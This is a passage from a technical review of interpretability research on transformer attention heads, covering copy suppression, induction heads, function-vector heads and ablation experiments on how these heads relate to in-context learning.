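At this low point, a group of heads was copying the repeated name, "John", to the output. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference in all three models. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads raised the logit of the new name, so they were copying the name they read rather than favouring a particular name.

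In Pythia 160M, head 8.9, which would later suppress "John", gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at training step 2,000. This rose to 85% by step 3,000 and was 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's final weights into the model at its low point, changing nothing else, and did the same in the two larger models.

| Model | Head | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | Share of the later improvement |
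|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% |

One head was enough to turn an average preference for the wrong name into a preference for the right one. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct earlier copying. It fits the overconfidence idea nearly as well, since there would be little confident copying to correct until copying had developed. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might also explain why copying develops before suppression. They say that only changing the data or the course of training could show which explanation is right.

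Their heads also differ from 10.7 in that they lower the logit of the repeated name, which helps with the task. Merullo and colleagues found the same for the negative head in GPT-2 medium. The experiments do not establish that earlier layers' prediction of "John" causes the heads to attend to it, so the heads may not meet the full definition of copy suppression.

### Suppressing true statements as well as false ones

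On some prompts, copy suppression can look like a preference for the truth. When a prompt starts with an instruction to redefine, followed by "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 small usually repeats "Indonesian". An earlier study found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the model towards "English" instead, and called them factual recall heads.

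In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated that work on 10,000 such prompts. They multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer and counted how often the model gave the true one. It did so 412 times with normal attention and 5,274 times with ten times as much. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, the model still mostly repeated the false answer.

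They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads recalled facts, they should have left the model's answer unchanged or strengthened it. Instead, with ten times the attention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, although it only had to repeat the answer from the prompt. Three heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar effect, and that model often produced "the" or "also" instead. The heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether or not it is true.

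Much of the apparent gain in accuracy came from another kind of copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the correct answer. With ten times the attention, the model gave the correct answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Suppressing the false answer let the model copy a different word, which often happened to be correct.

### Larger models and a much smaller one

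McDougall and colleagues applied the calculation that matches predicted tokens with keys to GPT-2 medium, and it singled out two heads. Both are among the three that most oppose the right answer on the IOI task. They also found heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B that suppress predicted tokens on ordinary text, but these had much smaller direct effects on the logits. Some did this on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens, so a search for anti-induction heads would have missed them. McDougall and colleagues suspect that models with more heads divide the suppression among them. They did not trace the mechanism in these models as they had for head 10.7.

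Specialisation by subject may be part of that spread. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 20.18 strongly opposed false answers about some subjects, such as places and languages, but had a negligible effect on others. The two negative heads in GPT-2 small varied in strength between subjects but mattered for all of them. Suppression may also be only part of what many heads do. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, where a model has to avoid repeating the ones it has already given. It reports that most heads both promoted some tokens and suppressed others.

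In one very small model, a suppressing head made the model more confident, which complicates the link between suppression and overconfidence. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in the training lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that such heads adjust confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it in a model that is often wrong and raising it in one that is nearly always right. But because the two heads are in the same layer, the suppressing head cannot use the copying head's prediction as input. It therefore shares only the last of head 10.7's three steps, lowering the logits of the tokens it attends to.

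*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Google's Gemma 3 12B that help make the model's original answer less likely when the question contains a negation. Restoring their outputs to the values they had without the negation shifted a normalised measure of preference between the two answers by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. For one of the five, restoring only what it had read from the answer tokens made the original answer more likely. Like head 10.7, that head attends to an answer and makes it less likely, but the study did not test whether it attends there because earlier layers predict that answer.

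## Testing the larger claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

The claim that some heads perform induction has held up well. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention patterns in small two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the real previous-token head's contribution to the model's predictions. A simple induction rule recovered about 65% of the real induction head's contribution, and allowing matches two tokens long recovered another 10%.

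Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. This larger claim does not follow from the first, since a head could perform induction perfectly and still be useful only for repeating text. Testing it requires a measure of in-context learning, and much of the later disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

### Measuring in-context learning by the loss

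"In-context learning" has two common meanings. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and the model has to solve another. The broader meaning covers any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues used the broader meaning because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. With $L_t$ for the average loss at the $t$-th token of a text, their measure is

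$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, it has fallen by 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The model then typically gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50 ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$).

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. The models' predictions also changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase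 that recurs. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This evidence covers both small and large models, but it is only correlational. Larger models have room for many other heads that build on earlier heads' output. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative explanation was that these heads form at the same time as induction heads and produce much of the in-context learning. They had also saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could not tell exactly when the changes happened.

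After the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for the model with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting one loss from the other removes it. Few-shot ability grows with model size, so the measure must miss much of it.

### Two interventions in small models

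Because a one-layer model has no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head, Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma\, k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\sigma$, between 0 and 1. In the text A B C D A, the key at B now contains part of the key for A, so a head in the first layer can match the final A to that key. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than timing alone. But the altered keys would help any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not only induction, and the researchers tried them only in models with one or two layers.

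In the other intervention, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one head from one snapshot of a model and measuring the loss on 10,000 texts. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.

Removing most of the other heads *increased* the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying improves the predictions more, so the score rises even though the model gets worse overall.

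They considered these ablations their best evidence, but ran them only on models with up to six layers because of the cost. Their own assessment of the whole case distinguishes carefully between models:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
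| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The altered keys, the ablations and the coincidence in training are three of the paper's six arguments. The other three make the claim about large models plausible without testing it: some induction heads also translate or match categories, the mechanism is known in small models, and small and large models are similar on every measure in the paper.

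Later work illustrates why models with MLPs are harder to judge. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small open models lowered their score for completing copied sequences. In Pythia 70M, removing the head lowered the score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer instead lowered it by 2.16. The induction head clearly contributes to copying, but the large effect of removing it does not show that it is the main contributor.

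### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), and measured performance on few-shot tasks instead of the loss. They ranked the heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers.

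Some of the tasks used strings of letters. The prompt might label "X H X H" as "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because it doesn't, and the model had to label a new string. Others used pairs of words, with a fruit and an animal labelled "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession labelled "Bar". The labels meant nothing, so the model had to learn the rule from the prompt. Without examples, it scored about 50% on the tasks with two labels.

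With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of the repeating-letter strings correctly. Removing the 1% of its heads with the highest induction scores reduced this to 59.7%, while removing random heads reduced it to 85.9%. The drop of 31.6 percentage points was the largest from removing 1% of heads, and removing 3% lowered accuracy by up to 39.8 points. The largest drops for InternLM2-20B were smaller, at 18.2 points for 1% and 36.0 points for 3%.

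These tasks require more than literal induction. At the final colon, a head that matched only on earlier colons would attend to the labels of every example, both "Foo" and "Bar". To help with the answer, it has to attend more to the examples that resemble the new one. For the word pairs, the researchers also excluded examples that shared both a word and a category pair with the question, so "mango monkey", for instance, could not appear before "mango shark".

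Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B eliminated 63.8% of this improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. With the induction heads removed, the model judged the sentiment of film reviews less accurately with examples than without them. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

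### Blocking the pattern and keeping the head

Removing a head can lower accuracy even if its induction pattern was not what made it useful. A head that scores well on random tokens might do something quite different on a prompt full of examples. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a second experiment, an attention knockout, which kept the heads in place but blocked them from attending to the tokens that the induction rule picks out.

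The knockout stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. It set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero after softmax. For example, the heads could not attend from a fruit to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, or from a colon to the labels that had followed earlier colons. If the heads helped by attending to something else, accuracy should hardly change. The knockout therefore tests more directly whether the interpretation of the attention pattern is right.

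The table gives accuracy with ten examples, after an intervention on 3% of heads.

| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeating letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeating letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
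| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Across all tasks with at least ten examples, blocking the pattern in Llama-3-8B did 57% to 95% as much damage as removing the heads. Most of these heads' contribution therefore depended on the tokens that the induction rule predicts.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction heads' attention pattern hurt performance more than removing the heads. This is probably because softmax shifts the blocked weight to other tokens, so the head writes information from the wrong places. Removing a head replaces its output with a harmless average.

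However, the tokens blocked in the knockout include the labels, and any head that learns from examples has to get information about the labels from somewhere. For the strings of letters, the researchers considered only labels, newlines and colons when deciding what to block. The knockout would therefore also impair a head that used the labels to work out the task without copying them. Crosbie and Shutova did not block the same tokens in other heads for comparison, so the experiment is stronger evidence about where these heads need to attend than about how they use the information they get there.

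### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Two groups of researchers found that certain heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. For example, researchers average these heads' outputs over many prompts that list words with their opposites. When they add the result to the residual stream on a prompt without examples, the model tends to produce opposites.

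In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To score a head on a task, they first average its output over correct prompts. They then run the model on prompts whose answers they have shuffled, such as "hot: dry, up: cold, wet: down, big:", and replace the head's output with that average. With $y$ for the right answer, here "small", the score is

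$$P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15. This score depends only on the head's output, whereas the induction score depends only on its attention pattern. A head with a high score can supply information about the task even when the examples are useless.

Not all heads that respond to the task help the model perform it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the examples' labels and finds that some of these heads oppose the right answer, much as negative heads do.

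Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

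They then removed heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to identify the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found.

The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt accounted for heads that rank high on both scores. Removing induction heads can lower accuracy because some of them are also function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, which suggests that the other induction heads mattered little. Accuracy still fell sharply when function-vector heads were removed and the top induction heads were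 kept.

This rules out a large role for heads that only perform induction. It is weaker evidence about heads that score high on both measures, because sparing them preserves both of their functions. If such a head identifies the task partly by induction, the whole effect still counts toward its role as a function-vector head.

### Why the studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict to the choice of measure. When they repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference, the order reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters: removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of ordinary text consists of repeated names and phrases, which copying helps to predict, but the answer to a few-shot prompt is often a word that has not appeared yet.

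A model can also score better on the token-loss difference without predicting any token better. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues compared an ordinary model of about 3 billion parameters with one that runs the same block of layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more between the early and later tokens, but it started higher than the ordinary model's and was still higher at the end of the text.

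The two kinds of head overlap, which may explain part of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who used few-shot tasks and still found a large effect. They selected heads by induction score alone, so they may have included function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat those tasks or use either of those models, so this explanation remains untested for the original results.

The tasks may matter just as much. "Foo" and "Bar" appear throughout Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, so a head that copies a label from the most similar example gives the right answer. Copying is much less useful for finding the opposite of "big". Both studies could therefore be right about their own tasks.

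The result also depends on the model's size and design. In the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Kapl and colleagues found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the looped model, and in a model grown during training by duplicating its layers, than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important in all of these models.

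### Induction on words and on roles

One possible objection is that these experiments define induction too narrowly. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models rely on a looser kind, in which a head looks for something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what came next. They also believed that the same heads do both the loose and the literal kind, but two studies from 2025 found loose forms of induction mostly in heads other than those that do the literal kind.

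In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues propose that token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept induction heads, they used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They saved a head's output just before the word was due to repeat and inserted it into an unrelated text at the position before "w". A head that copied only the next token would carry just "w", so if the insertion made "ax" more likely after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. For random strings, no head's effect on the later tokens was more than a third as large as the best heads' effect for real words.

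As expected, when the next word was "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first token and the concept heads to its last, where models tend to store a word's meaning. The researchers then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7B and asked the model to copy or transform lists of words.

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
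| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | unaffected | accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it has two ways to copy them. Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7B tended to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a program loop as an equivalent single line. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

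Bajaj and colleagues found the same dependence on token heads in another verbatim copying task. They showed models 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and asked them to copy a new list. Removing heads with high induction scores impaired copying more than removing random heads.

Concept heads and function-vector heads also seem to do different jobs, although the highest-scoring concept head in each of the two Llama models was also its highest-scoring function-vector head. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a run on a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". In similar experiments, inserting the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

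In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied a more abstract kind of induction in Llama-3-70B. Each prompt contained two groups of three unrelated words that followed the same rule, then a third group to complete. For example, after "cup tree cup" and "dog lamp dog", "pen road" should continue with "pen". The model answered correctly 95% of the time. No word occurs in more than one group, so the model can't find the answer by looking for an earlier "road".

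The researchers found that the model reaches its answer in three stages. Early heads record which words in a group match. Heads in the middle layers use the completed groups to predict the role of the missing word, such as "the same as the first". Later heads find the word with that role in the current group. The middle stage is a form of induction on roles instead of words.

A head's contribution to this middle stage barely correlated with its induction score on random tokens (0.13) but correlated strongly with its function-vector score (0.82). So on this task, the heads that perform abstract induction are largely the function-vector heads. If these count as induction heads, the larger claim conflicts much less with Yin and Steinhardt's results than it appears to. But the claim would then no longer be about the heads identified by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens.

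### Strengthening and weakening induction during training

None of the ablations so far settle whether models need induction heads to *develop* few-shot ability. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence that they do. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

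They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider an alternative, that function-vector heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. That would not easily explain why removing those with low induction scores does so much damage.

If induction were the bottleneck for few-shot learning, training that encourages induction should improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with random 20-token strings, each followed by an exact copy. These strings were common at first and gradually disappeared. They also trained other models for the same number of steps on ordinary text alone.

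In the two smaller sizes, the copied strings made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but the models did no better on few-shot tests. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text did best on a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. It also had higher early peaks in induction score, so the largest models don't clearly show stronger induction failing to help.

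Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. The table gives the change in accuracy on the simple tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With copied strings, induction heads removed | With copied strings, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
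| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on their best induction heads than those trained with copied strings did. Sabry and Belz think copied strings may produce several redundant heads, so losing some matters less. High induction scores therefore don't show that a model needs the heads. The experiment is less decisive about whether induction helps, because the copied strings also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit. The researchers also did not exclude function-vector heads when they removed induction heads.

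Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did the reverse and discouraged induction in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out the loss at every token that induction could predict, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the text. The model still received these tokens, 31.7% of the total, as input but wasn't trained to predict them.

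By the end of training, the model discouraged from induction had 66% lower accuracy at repeating random tokens than the ordinary model, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. Having less to learn from did not explain the lower accuracy. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored at least 93.5% on this test, even when the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens during training, while the model discouraged from induction scored 13.3%.

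They then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore also tested the models on prompts without it.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Induction discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

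The two models performed about equally well on standard prompts. The second row is a hard test for a model that copies, since every answer it could copy is wrong. But the ordinary model scored lower there, which indicates that copying accounted for some of its success on standard prompts.

Few-shot ability also developed at about the same time in both models, although the token-loss difference never jumped suddenly in the model discouraged from induction. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this difference only at tokens that copying could not predict, it did not jump in the ordinary model either. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw early in training mostly reflects models learning to copy.

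Function-vector heads still formed in the model whose training discouraged induction, and removing them still damaged its few-shot performance. This is evidence against the idea that strong induction heads must form before function-vector heads can. But the training did not eliminate induction, so weak induction heads may be enough.

### Which claim each experiment supports

The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is well supported only for small models without MLPs, and only when in-context learning is measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. No experiment described here shows that heads with high induction scores account for most few-shot learning in a large model.

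| Experiment | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, ablations in small models | Induction heads cause most of the token-loss difference in models without MLPs |
| Olsson and colleagues, training of large models | Induction heads and the token-loss difference develop together |
| Crosbie and Shutova, removing heads | Some heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot tasks, especially when the answer is in the prompt |
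| Crosbie and Shutova, blocking the pattern | Those heads depend on the tokens that the induction rule picks out |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on heads that only perform induction |
| Feucht and colleagues | Verbatim copying and copying by meaning rely on largely different heads |
| Yang and colleagues | Heads with low induction scores can perform a more abstract kind of induction |
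| Sabry and Belz | Encouraging induction in training does not reliably improve few-shot learning |
| Şahin and colleagues | Few-shot learning can develop while induction stays weak |

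## How many of the right heads a pattern score finds

Few-shot learning may depend mostly on heads other than those with the highest induction scores. The score is also an imperfect guide to which heads matter for copying repeated random tokens, even though it is defined on that kind of text. Experiments from 2026 found that it missed some heads that this copying needs and picked out some that the model can do without. They also found heads that are hard to classify as either error.

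### What the top five heads leave out

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how much of a model's copying depends on its five top-scoring induction heads and how much on a larger group around them. (This is not the Wang who led the IOI study.)

Wang found the larger groups from the weights alone. The composition score described earlier measures how strongly one head reads what another writes, and Wang computed it for every pair of heads in different layers. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between such pairs, counting queries, keys and values separately. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they span. A standard algorithm then sorted the heads into communities, with many links inside each community and fewer between them. One community of 30 heads contained all five top-scoring induction heads.

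To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. In GPT-2 small, the average loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, so copying reduced the loss by 12.40 nats. The table gives the percentage of this reduction that disappeared when Wang replaced heads' outputs with averages.

| Model | Community size | Top five induction heads removed | Community removed, except those heads | Whole community removed | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
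|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

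A value above 100% means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The top five heads never accounted for all of the copying, and in the two larger GPT-2 models they accounted for almost none of it.

Pattern scores miss some heads that act earlier in the mechanism. An induction score, for example, is not designed to find previous-token heads, although copying depends on them. Other missing heads seem to cover for one another. In GPT-2 small, removing previous-token head 4.11 destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 non-induction heads in the community destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, so head 4.11 and the other 24 could each largely make up for the loss of the other.

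The cut-off also explains part of this result. Wang took the top five heads in every model, whether it had 144 heads or 1,024. Xu found that it took eleven heads to abolish induction in Pythia 410M, so some of the missing heads may also have high induction scores but rank sixth or lower. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a short list of heads than against the score.

The controls are convincing for GPT-2 small and medium but harder to interpret for other models. In Pythia 2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so Wang could not choose the same number of other heads from each layer. The same-layer control therefore included 222 heads from the community itself, and it removed 90.5% of the gain. This result is not evidence that the community differs from other heads in its layers, but it suggests that losing a random half of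 the community is enough to stop most copying.

The other control for Pythia 2.8B removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community and destroyed only 2.9% of the gain. This is good evidence that the heads needed for copying are inside the community. But the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so this result does little to narrow down which heads copying needs.

Removing the community from GPT-2 large also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means much of the damage in that model was general. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did nearly as much harm as removing the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. The communities can also miss heads. In Pythia 160M, the community included only three of the top five induction heads, and removing those three destroyed 18.5% of the gain, compared with 60.0% for all five.

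### High scores with weak effects

*Reading Without a Reader* examines the highest-scoring induction head in each of eight small models. It sets that head's output to zero and compares the resulting loss of copying with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads.

| Model | Top induction score | Drop in copying score | Standard deviations above random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.1 |
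| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | −0.06 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| OPT 125M | 0.94 | 0.47 | 9.6 |
| OPT 350M | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.87 | 1.41 | 0.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.98 | 1.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.97 | 0.09 | 2.1 |

All eight heads have nearly perfect attention patterns, but removing them had a statistically significant effect in only three models: OPT 125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In GPT-2 small, removal slightly improved copying. The lowest-scoring head, in Pythia 70M, had the second-largest effect.

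The drop in Pythia 70M was 15 times as large as the significant drop in Pythia 410M, but it was not itself significant, because removing random heads from Pythia 70M also had widely varying effects. That model has only 48 heads, so many of them may matter for copying or for the model's general functioning.

The GPT-2 heads may not be false positives. Wang found that removing five induction heads from GPT-2 small destroyed most of its copying, so the top head probably contributes but the others can replace it. In GPT-2 medium, removing even five heads had little effect, so the top head there could be either useless or replaceable.

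### Heads that change jobs during training

A head can also pass the test at one point in training and fail it later. In the training study described earlier, Xu applied the induction cut-off of 50 to every head in three models at successive checkpoints, and compared the heads that passed when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE 1B-7B.

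An overlap of a third can mean that half the heads stayed the same, since two sets of four heads with two in common have an overlap of 2/6. In OLMo 1B, no head dropped out, and the overlap is low only because others joined later. But in the other two models, strong induction heads lost the pattern. In OLMoE, the two heads that were most selective at first fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

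Xu removed these former induction heads to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia 1B, three of them had become attention sinks. Removing them early in training lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training raised it by 0.3 points. One former induction head in OLMoE also became a sink, and removing it at the end of training had no more effect than removing a random head.

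The two strongest former induction heads in OLMoE became duplicate-token heads. Removing one of them, 6.1, from the finished model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that answers only 4% to 5% of these sequences correctly. The drop was 5.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of removing random heads. An induction score misses this head, and it also misses head 3.15, which was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never behaved like an induction head. Removing 3.15 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

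Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is a step in induction. This is true of induction by query composition, but the usual mechanism relies on key composition and has no separate step for it. Duplicate-token heads might still help the usual mechanism by adding to the induction head's query, as the causal scrubbing experiment suggested. Removing the two heads showed that they matter, but not which mechanism they serve, and only one of the three models had former induction heads of this kind.

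Induction heads may be more stable late in training. Xu also studied a model the size of GPT-2 small whose training switched from one collection of web pages to another. The same five heads passed the cut-off of 50 before and after the switch, but the second phase was short and the two collections were similar.

### The same task with different patterns

The score's errors are harder to predict for tasks that combine several steps. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested the same three models on four such tasks, including IOI. For IOI, Xu removed from each model the previous-token heads, the induction heads, the five heads that attended most selectively to the right name, and five that attended strongly to the repeated name. The table gives the change in the percentage of sentences for which the right name was the most likely next token.

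| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads attending to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in nearly every sentence, but a different group of heads mattered most in each. Someone who knew the GPT-2 small circuit and searched only for heads that attend to the right name would have found important heads in OLMoE, but in Pythia would have found heads that seemed slightly harmful.

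Xu concludes that the heads in Pythia that attend to the right name only read an answer that earlier heads have already computed. Another of Xu's results suggests that they do more. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy at about 57%. Removing the heads that attend to the right name as well lowered it to 37.6%, and the model then slightly favoured the wrong name on average, so these heads matter once the others are gone.

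A search for heads that attend to the right name may also mix ordinary name movers with negative ones. Heads that attend to the repeated name might redirect the name movers, as S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, or lower that name's logit directly. Xu did not separate these kinds of heads, which might explain some of the differences between the models.

How important a head seems also depends on the measure. Removing the heads in OLMoE that attend to the repeated name barely changed the model's accuracy, but the average logit difference between the two names, which measures how strongly the model favors the right one, fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

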